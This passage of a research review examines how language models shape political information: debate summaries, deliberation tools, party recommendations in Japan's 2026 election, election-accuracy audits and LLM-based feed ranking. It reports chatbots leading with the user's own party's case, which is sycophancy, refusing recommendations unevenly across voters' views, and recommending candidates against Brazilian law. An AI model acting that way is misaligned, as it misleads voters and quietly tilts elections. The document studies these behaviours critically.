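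Breaking the task into steps did help. In the most effective version, the model summarised each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the material under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. This made speaking order matter much less, although the Claude and GPT-5 summaries lost some accuracy for the earliest speakers.

In DeliberationBank, by contrast, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect. The two models in that test, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3, may be less sensitive to order. The studies also measure different things: DeliberationBank scores whether the summary reflects an opinion, whoever wrote it, while the parliamentary study looks at whether the summary mentions each speaker. When several members make the same point, a summary can include it but leave out most of their names. That may be good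 enough for a citizen who wants to know the arguments, but not for one who wants to know what their own representative said.

The summaries were also less accurate for speakers of languages with less text online. Working in steps did not fix this, and neither did using the Parliament's official English translations, which is surprising because the model then reads only English. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that some meaning was lost in the translations, many of which went through a third language. Their comparison software may also work less well in the smaller languages, which could explain part of the gap.

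The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre members had said. Phi-4 did too, but this became visible only when the stepwise method made it leave out fewer speakers. The models disadvantaged the parties to the right mainly by leaving out what their members had said, and there was little sign that they attributed invented statements to them. The researchers had no human summaries for comparison, and a press officer summarising the same debates would also favour some speakers.

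### Do models leave out certain kinds of argument?

A summary could include every group and still leave out the kind of argument that some groups rely on. Spangher and colleagues raise this worry in DOCKET, although they tested feedback that models wrote on proposed US regulations, not summaries. The table compares the arguments in that feedback with those in public comments.

| Share of claims | Public comments | GPT-5-mini |
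|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Arguments about right and wrong | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Opposition to the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The researchers infer that a model with these tendencies might also summarise a hundred thousand comments as mostly procedural points. The agency would then learn "what the median lawyer would have said", which it already knew, and people who write about their own lives would be the most disadvantaged.

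This worry is reasonable, but it has not been shown to be true. As with news, a model's own answers may be a poor guide to its summaries, because a summariser works from other people's arguments. For example, the models that Najera and colleagues tested were good at recognising opposition to a rule, even though models in DOCKET seldom expressed any.

Spangher and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the legal language of a proposed rule leads models to write like lawyers. If they are right, a summariser given both the rule and the comments would be more likely to drop personal stories than one given only the comments, and an agency could easily try both.

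### A mediator that asks for objections

Some systems give minorities a chance to object to a summary before it is final. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and the model drafts several statements meant to express common ground. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one. The model then writes revised versions, and the members rank those.

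In the most direct comparison with human summarisers, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) report that their 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, puts the preference at only 56 per cent.

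Accounts of the experiment differ on how well the machine represented minority opinions. According to the article's abstract, quoted in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the machine "prominently incorporated dissenting voices". Gudiño-Rosero writes that participants thought it reflected minority viewpoints better than the human mediators did. But according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the machine's statements and the mediators' did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority position. The machine probably included dissent about as much as a person would have. That is still useful, because a model can serve far more groups than human mediators can.

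Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the revised statements mentioned minority critiques, but that support tended to grow more for the majority's position.

The ranking step also favours majorities. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to combine the members' rankings, which picks any draft that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. In a group of five, three people who agree can therefore choose the winner every time. The other two depend on the critique round, and their critiques may not change the text.

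### A guarantee for groups above a certain size

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a way to condense many opinions into a short list of statements using a rule from the theory of elections called justified representation. When k statements represent n people, the rule protects any group of at least n/k people who would all approve of the same statement. It guarantees that at least one member of that group approves of something on the list.

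That guarantee is weak because satisfying one member of a group is enough to meet it. The researchers therefore use a stronger version, which assigns each statement to an equal share of the people. It rules out any group of n/k people who would all reach some level of satisfaction with one alternative statement when none of them reaches that level with their assigned statement.

With 100 residents and five points, n/k is 20. The 20 traders on Mill Street are just enough to qualify for the guarantee if they can agree on a statement. The 10 disabled residents are too few, and would need a summary with at least ten points. So the guarantee only protects minorities of at least n/k people, and the council sets that threshold when it chooses the length of the summary.

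The disabled residents may still benefit from the way the method builds its list. It finds a statement that suits 20 people as well as possible, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest. In the simplest case, three statements cover 60 supporters and one covers the traders. The last statement then has to suit the remaining 10 supporters and the 10 disabled residents. A proposal to close the street but let disabled drivers through might suit them all. A language model can write this proposal even if no resident suggested it, whereas earlier methods could only pick from statements that participants had written.

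The language model also predicts how much each person would like a statement they have never seen. The original guarantee assumes that the model does both jobs perfectly, which no model does. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for models that make mistakes. If the model's predicted ratings can be off by up to β, and its statements can fall short of the best available rating by up to δ, the method may overlook alternatives that would improve a group's satisfaction by up to 2β + δ.

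Mistakes also multiply the number of people a group needs for protection by 1/(γμ), where γ and μ are numbers up to 1 that measure how close the model comes to finding the most widely supported statement within the permitted length. If γμ is 0.8, the threshold on Mill Street rises from 20 people to 25, and the traders lose their protection.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. The proof covers only the choice of statements, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has understood what people wrote. Someone with an unusual opinion may be especially hard to predict.

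### Do models represent a party better than its press office does?

Political parties have internal minorities too, but seldom mention them in press releases. Gudiño-Rosero tested whether a model could do better, using simulated versions of 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. He based each simulation on the lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, a model drafted statements on behalf of a party. The simulated lawmakers rated the drafts and identified what was missing, and the model revised its text over five rounds.

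He then divided each party into factions by how its members had voted. A statement counted as covering a faction if the faction's simulated members gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Every faction had equal weight, however small. The table shows how often the model's statements clearly covered more factions than the party's press release on the same proposal. It also shows how closely the simulated lawmakers' ratings of press releases matched ratings based on what the real lawmakers had said about each proposal.

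| Party | Proposals on which the model covered more factions | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The model's statements were rated higher than the press releases in 47 of 62 cases, even though only the statements were limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). But the ratings came from simulated lawmakers, and the simulations were poor for some parties. The model's statements won in nine of ten cases for the Centre, which means little if the party's simulated members hardly resemble the real ones. When Gudiño-Rosero based the ratings on the lawmakers' speeches about each proposal, the model's statements still won in 29 of 42 cases, but in only three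 of seven for the Liberals.

The contest also favoured the model, which revised its statements to satisfy the same simulated lawmakers who would grade them. The press officers had no such help, and they were not trying to represent every faction, since a press release is supposed to persuade voters and show a united party. A fairer test would ask a party official to write a statement that all the factions could accept.

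In one example, the Centre party opposed a proposal for a national climate fund, and both its press release and the model's statement cited the cost to the federal budget. The model's statement added concerns about pressure on the cantons and too much centralisation, but left out the press release's point about existing spending on biodiversity. It also used "we" throughout, so voters couldn't tell which concerns the whole party shared and which came from one wing. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that future versions state the party's position and then list the points on which its members disagree.

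## What do chatbots tell voters, and which parties do they recommend?

A voter with no time to read what each party says can ask a chatbot which one to support. The chatbot must either name one party or decline to choose. Either response can favour a party, though voters may ignore the advice.

### One recommendation from eleven parties

Japan held a snap election for its lower house on 8 February 2026, after a 13-day campaign. In the final week, Miyazaki and Hall had five models advise invented voters for their paper *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026). They studied the part of the ballot on which people choose a party rather than a candidate, so there was no reason to recommend a tactical vote.

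Each invented voter had a gender and lived in an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions. Most also had a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues, while a control group stated no position. These combinations gave 1,100 different voters. The researchers presented them to the models day after day, for a total of 36,300 queries. The prompt told the model to search the web, pick one of 11 named parties and briefly explain why.

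When the voter stated no position, three of the five models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41 to 50 per cent of the time. None recommended the Japanese Communist Party in more than about 7 per cent of cases.

A single policy position could change the recommendations more than any demographic factor. Supporting an amendment to Japan's pacifist constitution raised the Liberal Democratic Party's (LDP's) share of recommendations by 50 to 68 percentage points, and opposing it raised the Communists' share by 37 to 98 points. Gender, the strongest demographic factor, changed the LDP's share by 0.5 to 7 points. The table shows how many points some left-leaning positions added to the Communists' share.

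| Voter's position | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | 57 | 67 | 85 | 91 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | 9 | 48 | 44 | 28 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 |

Across all 12 left-leaning positions, the average rise ranged from 29 points for GPT-4o Mini to 60 for Grok. The consumption tax was an exception, probably because six of the eleven parties, including some on the right, wanted to cut it permanently or abolish it.

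The parties' policies alone can't explain the recommendations. Miyazaki and Hall compared the recommendations with the parties' manifestos and their answers to a newspaper questionnaire, and found no left-leaning position that only the Communists held. The Social Democrats usually agreed with the Communists, and the left-wing party Reiwa often did. On China, the Social Democrats supported closer ties, while the Communists neither supported nor opposed them. Yet telling GPT-5 Mini that Japan should cooperate with China raised the Communists' share of recommendations by 60 points.

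The same model recommended the LDP far more often to voters who wanted more foreign workers, although the LDP had taken no position on that question either. The prompt included the argument that labour shortages were bankrupting companies, so the model may have responded to its pro-business tone. Models seem to match voters to parties based on the parties' general reputations at least as much as their stated positions.

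### Does an open party website explain the pattern?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to how easily models can read the Communist Party's material. The party's newspaper, *Akahata*, is free online and looks like any other news site, with a masthead and signed editorials, whereas major Japanese newspapers restrict AI crawlers. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall's account of the study, adds that two of those newspapers, Asahi and Nikkei, have sued the AI search company Perplexity.

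The party's website was among the most cited. In a separate test, four models classified web addresses as either news media or public relations. They recognised newspapers and broadcasters almost every time but sometimes labelled party pages as news. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* concludes that the sources the models could access drove the results.

But the models' citations fit this explanation poorly. Party websites were the main type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while the web-only version of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, above all Nikkei. If a shortage of journalism pushed models towards the Communists, Grok should have recommended them less often than GPT-5 Mini did, but its average rise was slightly larger.

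The researchers ran a better test on 11 March, after the election, by turning off web search. Left-leaning positions still raised the Communists' share in all four models they retested. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed about the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

A smaller test a week later, with 100 profiles, gave similar results for newer and larger models. Left-leaning positions raised the Communists' share by 56 points in GPT-5.4 with web search and 60 without, by 43 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.6, and by 46 and 40 in Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared because it refused to recommend a party in 96 of 100 cases without search.

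Retrieval therefore can't be the whole cause, though it probably matters for some models. The party's openness could also have affected the models through their training data, if developers collected years of *Akahata* articles while newspapers kept theirs behind paywalls. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could at least measure the effect of retrieval by removing the party's website from the search results and asking the same questions again.

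### How the format of the question affects the result

Part of the concentration may come from making the model choose one party. A model that rates the Communists as only slightly more suitable than the Social Democrats and Reiwa will still name the Communists nearly every time.

Real voters also have more than one opinion. Someone who opposes nuclear power but wants stricter immigration rules might get a different recommendation than either of the study's single-issue voters did. The study used no real voters and no follow-up questions, so it shows what models recommend under these conditions, not how anyone voted.

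Unlike chatbots, traditional online voting guides such as the Dutch StemWijzer and the German Wahl-O-Mat ask for the user's view on a series of statements, compare the answers with the parties' positions and show how closely each party matches. Wahl-O-Mat had more than 21 million users in 2021, according to Free Systems. Stanford FSI recommends that election commissions publish party positions in a form that AI systems can read, which would let a chatbot make the same comparison.

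Chatbots can favour a few parties even when given a fuller voter profile. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots with profiles based on established voting guides. In more than 56 per cent of cases, they put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They almost never put the Christian Democrats first, even when a profile matched that party's positions. The result resembles the Japanese one, in which most of the large shifts were towards the LDP or the Communists.

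New parties may be at an even greater disadvantage. When voters stated no position, all the models recommended the far-right Sanseito and the recently founded Team Mirai less often than their strong results in Japan's election would suggest. Letting Grok search X as well as the web helped some smaller parties a little. Reiwa gained 1.9 points, Team Mirai 0.7 and the Social Democrats 0.6, while the LDP lost 1.4 and the Communists 1.0.

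### Does the answer change with the voter?

People may also tell a chatbot who they are without stating a policy view. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects answers. The MIT-led team wrote 573 questions in 22 versions each, some with an added line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They put the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost every day from late July to mid-November 2024 and collected more than 16 million responses (MIT CSAIL, *Peering inside political AI*).

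To compare so many answers, the team converted them into lists of numbers. The distance between two answers with lists **u** and **v** is

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A distance of 0 means the lists point in the same direction, and 1 means the answers have little in common. Changing the user's stated identity produced an average distance of about 0.08. Some of that is noise, since answers to simple factual questions about the election process varied too. Answers varied more when the models discussed the candidates or analysed the election. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally least. GPT-4o's answers changed more with the user's party than with gender or ethnicity.

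The distance shows that answers differ, but not whether the difference matters politically. An example about the healthcare debate tells us more. When the user claimed to be a Democrat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began with the Democrats' support for wider access and affordable care. When the user claimed to be a Republican, it began with Republican aims such as less government involvement, and later mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Only the Democrat's answer mentioned Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public insurance, but the team cut answers off after roughly 100 words, so the Republican's answer might have mentioned it later.

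Both answers covered the dispute over the Affordable Care Act, and neither was plainly wrong. But the first few lines of each mostly gave the case of the reader's own party, which is a mild form of sycophancy. Cen told Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and add depth as the conversation continues.

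The daily record also showed changes a single test would have missed. On 3 September, answers from several Claude and GPT models changed at once, with no announced update. Most of the changes were small differences in wording, but they show that an audit's findings can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Refusing to answer can favour a side

Refusing to recommend any party keeps a chatbot neutral only if it refuses voters on every side equally often. In the Japanese study, GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1 per cent of right-leaning voters and 16.4 per cent of left-leaning ones. The refusal rate was higher for people who wanted fewer foreign workers (37.9 per cent) or stricter rules on permanent residency (37.2 per cent), so parties with those policies lost recommendations they might otherwise have received.

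GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party most often when the voter stated no position, in 55.3 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused in 66 per cent of such cases but almost never when the voter stated one. Grok never refused, and would quite likely suggest the LDP to an undecided voter.

When chatbots decline to judge candidates, they can also protect the one with the best-known weakness. Cen and colleagues asked models which US candidate best fitted adjectives such as "weak" or "popular". The models declined to pick one more than 40 per cent of the time for every adjective, and did so more often for "weak" and "incompetent" than for "popular" and "tenacious". Despite heavy news coverage of Joe Biden's age, they linked "weak" about equally with all the candidates, so the researchers suspected a safeguard. Such a safeguard could spare any candidate an unfair insult, but it would give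 the most help to a candidate whose fitness voters already questioned.

Hall reports in Free Systems that GPT-5.4, when asked how to vote in a Florida congressional race, declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare the candidates with the user's values. It then repeated a candidate's claim to care about affordability without checking it against the record, which favours candidates who write appealing websites. Hall would like chatbots to accept the voter's values but test the candidates' claims, though this would require the model to make more political judgements, which could be slanted.

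Chatbots don't consistently refuse to recommend candidates. In a study by the campaign group Ekō, Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates before Brazil's election, in breach of the country's electoral laws (OECD, *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, 2026). The day before the US midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates there too.

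*AI and Elections*, an audit by the American pro-democracy group States United, happened to record a change in how Google responds to election questions. Around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing written AI answers with lists of links, although it sometimes switched back. The written answers had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the lists averaged 9.6 links and no explanation, so readers got more sources but no guidance on which to trust. When Google's AI was asked for the reason, its answer mentioned accuracy and making money from search, but a model's output is weak evidence about its maker's decisions.

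### Why error rates range from zero to 90 per cent

Wrong information about voting procedures can make someone lose their vote. Four audits before the 2026 midterms tested how accurately chatbots answered election questions, and their results differed widely.

States United asked ChatGPT and Google simple questions such as how to register and when the primary was. In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. Early in 2026, none of 402 responses contained one, even though the researchers added harder questions about mail voting and candidates. They also dropped three of the original six states, so the two rounds aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real.

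*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, describes a harder test. In June, the researchers asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten states, chosen partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. They marked an answer down if an omission could cause a voter to miss a deadline or lose a ballot. In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, 16 per cent were incomplete, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best at 89 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst at 61 per cent.

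The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories. Its researchers posed as users sympathetic to the theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, said that every chatbot disputed every theory, but a third of the responses contained a factual error, and half contained an error or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so some of these citations may once have been correct.

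The highest figure comes from Forum AI, a company that pays Hall as an adviser. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Ninety per cent of the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, so more than half failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively.

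| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting information, three states | A factual error | 0% |
| ISD, English | Detailed voting rules, ten states | Outdated or wrong information | 12% |
| ISD, English | The same | The above, or a harmful omission | 29% |
| Brennan Center | Conspiracy theories, with repeated pressure | A factual error | About 33% |
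| Forum AI | Election questions within a wider news test | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Brennan Center | Conspiracy theories, with repeated pressure | A factual error or bad citation | 50% |
| Forum AI | Election questions within a wider news test | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A chatbot that explains why a conspiracy theory is false therefore has many more chances to make a mistake than one that gives the date of an election. These audits measured different things, so they don't show whether chatbots are 90 per cent unreliable or almost perfect.

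ISD found that models did badly on rules that had recently changed or that depended on circumstances. For Pennsylvania, every model said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. For Arizona, most said voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, but the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

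ISD also asked the models leading questions based on false or misleading claims. In English, the models rejected 91 per cent of these claims and affirmed about 1 per cent, which is consistent with the Brennan Center's result. They were less firm on subjects with fewer fact-checks. Five of the six failed to reject a claim about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina, but that failure is easier to defend because the state threw out a 2018 congressional election result over that kind of fraud.

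Answers without errors can still leave out candidates. In States United's second round, 88.9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor were incomplete, as were 44.4 per cent of Google's written answers. Every written answer about Arizona's race, which had at least nine declared candidates, left out at least one. The omitted candidates are probably mostly lesser-known ones, whose supporters are harmed most when voters assume the list is complete.

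### Worse answers in Spanish

ISD asked all its questions in both English and Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers to the practical questions was 71 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Spanish, and the share with outdated or wrong information was 12 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5's share of accurate and complete answers fell only from 89 to 82 per cent, but Muse Spark's fell from 61 to 38 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 64 to 40 per cent.

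Omissions caused about two thirds of the decline. Spanish answers more often got the basic point right but left out the deadline, the exception or the list of accepted documents. For the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, 77 per cent of English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 42 per cent of Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length doesn't explain the difference. Literal translation caused some confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

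Some of the gap may arise because models skip the web search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. If this is the cause, developers could narrow the gap fairly easily by making the model search whenever someone asks about voting rules, in any language. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 16-point gap across 900 pairs of answers.

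The gap between Spanish and English almost disappeared for the leading questions, with models rejecting 89 per cent of the claims in Spanish. However, they sent the user to an official source in 69 per cent of Spanish answers, compared with 81 per cent of English ones.

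## Do recommender systems built on language models narrow what people see?

Unlike chatbots, which respond to questions, feeds show people political posts they never asked for. Social networks and news apps hold far more items than anyone could read, so the ranking largely determines what people see. Language models now do some of that ranking, which has revived concern about filter bubbles. A model that consistently favours certain outlets or opinions could put them at the top of many feeds at once.

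### From thousands of posts to the top of a feed

X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In the description it released with the May 2026 version, X (2026) sets out the steps. The software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that match the user's past activity. It removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying, lingering or reporting. The score is

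score = Σ weight × P(reaction)

Reactions such as blocking have negative weights. The software then lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and shows the top posts.

The weight given to each reaction affects which posts a user sees first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog's reading of a later version of the code, reports a weight of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second the user is expected to spend on a post. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a calm explainer about the Mill Street closure and would read it for 5 seconds. Ignoring other reactions, the explainer scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A shouting match that the user has only a 10 per cent chance of liking, but would watch for 20 seconds, scores 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so it ranks higher. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 apparently left out time spent on a post. The Knight First Amendment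 Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this omission because people linger on posts they would never endorse.

Recommender systems can use a language model in several ways. The model can read each post and label it, for example as hostile, so that the system can move it up or down. It can rank the items itself, using a description of the user or a list of what they have read. Or it can follow the user's written instructions, as in Attie, a feed builder from the social network Bluesky that runs on Claude. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) describes Attie and several similar tools.

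Most evidence on why such systems might narrow a feed comes from offline tests. Researchers give a model stored articles or posts and record which ones it chooses, but they don't show the results to readers.

### Popular headlines and large accounts

A model trained on people's clicks can memorize popular headlines. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026), a researcher at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 20 million reading sessions to write the title of the article a reader would open next. Given 193,815 titles, the model produced 20,689 different continuations, while the articles that readers most often opened after those titles included 101,026 different ones.

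One garbled headline, about whether our decisions are really our own, appeared 25,840 times, in about 13 per cent of the outputs. The model suggested it after an article on Chinese New Year travel and after another on job losses at Twitter. The model tended to reproduce titles more exactly, and suggest them more often, when more readers had opened them, though both correlations were moderate.

This model recommended poorly, naming the exact next article only 2,461 times, or about 1.3 per cent of the time. Ishihara also trained a version on sessions in which no target title appeared twice. It produced almost twice as many different titles, but they were more alike in meaning and only 81 were correct. The second training set was also a hundredth of the size of the first, so we can't tell from this test whether removing repetition caused the change. Not all language models make popularity bias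 worse. Ishihara cites work by Lichtenberg and colleagues in which a general-purpose model recommending films showed less of it than conventional systems.

Models can also favour well-known users even when they see no audience figures. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly choose ten posts from pools of 100. The posts came from 1,000 X users who had described themselves in a survey. When the models saw only the text, the users they chose had 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models also saw likes and reposts, the average for chosen users rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts can raise averages like these, but showing likes and reposts clearly gave a further advantage to posts that already had attention.

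### Familiar outlets

An outlet's name can affect how a language model ranks an article, even when the content stays the same. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories that had the same content but different outlets' names. The larger models in particular strongly favoured some outlets over others.

The team then tested the models on 3,855 real news events, each covered by one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and they chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference, and sometimes strengthened it. So part of the models' apparent preference for left-wing articles is a preference for particular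 outlets.

A language model's preference for certain sources may be useful to a reader in a hurry, since some outlets are more reliable than others. But the preference can also outweigh the quality of the item. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested models that chose products, hotels and research papers. When the worse item came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the model chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. Hiding the source weakened the effect. The rate may differ for news, where "worse" is harder to define.

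A small preference in a model's scoring can be enough to remove an outlet from view. Suppose a news app shows the five highest-scoring articles about Mill Street, and its model adds 0.03 to the score of any well-known outlet. A little-known outlet's article that would have ranked fifth then drops off the list if a well-known outlet's article was less than 0.03 behind it.

| Outlet | Whose case it mainly presents | Score for content | Score with source preference |
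|---|---|---|---|
| National daily | Supporters | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Public broadcaster | Traders | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| City newspaper | Supporters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Disability newsletter | Disabled residents | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Regional TV station | Traders | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| National tabloid | Supporters | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The newsletter drops from fourth place to sixth and disappears from the list, along with the only article about reaching the pharmacy. Any bonus above 0.02 would have pushed it off the list. A consistent preference removes the newsletter from every feed that uses the model, whereas random errors of the same size would remove it from only some residents' feeds. Switching to another model may not help, because Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences mostly favoured the same outlets.

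### The order of the list

When a language model ranks a whole list at once, the order in which it receives the items can affect the ranking. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), moving one irrelevant film through the input list, with everything else unchanged, shifted the film's average rank by up to 3.09 places. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right musical instrument higher when it came first in the input list than when it came tenth or twentieth.

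A drop of three places would push the newsletter out of the top five. But order narrows what a whole population sees only if it favours the same items every time. The effect is mostly noise if the software shuffles the list for each user, but some outlets could lose out every time if it always lists articles from most to least popular.

Sensitivity to the order of candidates is also the easiest of these problems to fix. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a ranker designed so that the order of the candidates barely affects its rankings, with competitive results on films and books. X's ranker scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so it should avoid the problem too.

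### The politics of readers and authors

Personalised recommendations can favour a viewer's political side even when nobody asks for that. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested models with invented viewing histories that each covered one topic from one political side. The models ranked videos on that topic from across the spectrum, with instructions that asked for personalisation and didn't mention politics. Every model moved videos that matched the history's politics up and opposing ones down, most strongly for histories at the extremes. An older method, which matches texts by similarity, did the same but less strongly.

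This comes closest to the classic filter bubble, and it happens even when users don't state their party. But the histories were unusually one-sided, and a model can infer much less about the politics of someone who watches cookery, football and the occasional speech.

Models also make politically relevant choices when they have no information about the reader. For *Polarization by Default*, Pagan and colleagues had three models produce 5,400 top-ten lists from posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The models favoured polarised posts under nearly every instruction, including "Rank these posts". Topic may partly explain this, because the models also favoured news over posts about daily life.

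On X, left-leaning authors' share rose from about 18 per cent of the pool to 27 per cent of the chosen posts (up 9.0 percentage points), while right-leaning authors' share fell from about 43 to 39 per cent (down 4.2 points). The right remained the larger group, so these figures don't support the paper's description of the change as inverting the pool's political make-up. The researchers used other language models to guess each author's politics.

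The later study, in which the people who wrote the posts had stated their own politics, found a different pattern. When given only the text, the models over-represented left-leaning authors by 3.8 points and right-leaning ones by 2.6, and under-represented centrists by 4.9 points and the centre-right by 2.4. This is partly because the models tended to choose long, negative and opinionated posts about news. An author's ideology had little effect on any one choice. Pagan and colleagues found that it accounted for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in what the models chose, compared with 4.4 per cent for topic. They also found that telling the models who the authors were changed little, so hiding authors' identities wouldn't remove the skew.

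In the first study, the advantage for left-leaning authors also depended on the instruction. It almost disappeared when researchers asked the model for posts likely to be popular, and was largest when they asked for posts that would start a debate. A user who tells a feed builder "show me interesting arguments" may therefore change the feed's political balance without meaning to.

Finally, models may favour text that other models wrote. Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Khan and colleagues, found a "self-preference" in language models used as judges. *AI–AI bias* (2025), by Laurito and colleagues, found that models choosing between products, papers or films tended to pick those with model-written descriptions. If feeds behave the same way, a campaign that has a chatbot write its posts would have an advantage over a resident who writes their own. These tests didn't involve political feeds,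 so this is the least certain of the proposed causes.

### A language model re-ranks real feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues), published in *Science* in November 2025, describes an experiment that used a language model to change what people saw on X. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feeds as they loaded. Each person took part for ten days, the first three of which served as a baseline.

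The model scored political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. It flagged posts that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a third of the political posts people saw and a tenth of all posts.

Two experiments ran in parallel, each with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 flagged posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

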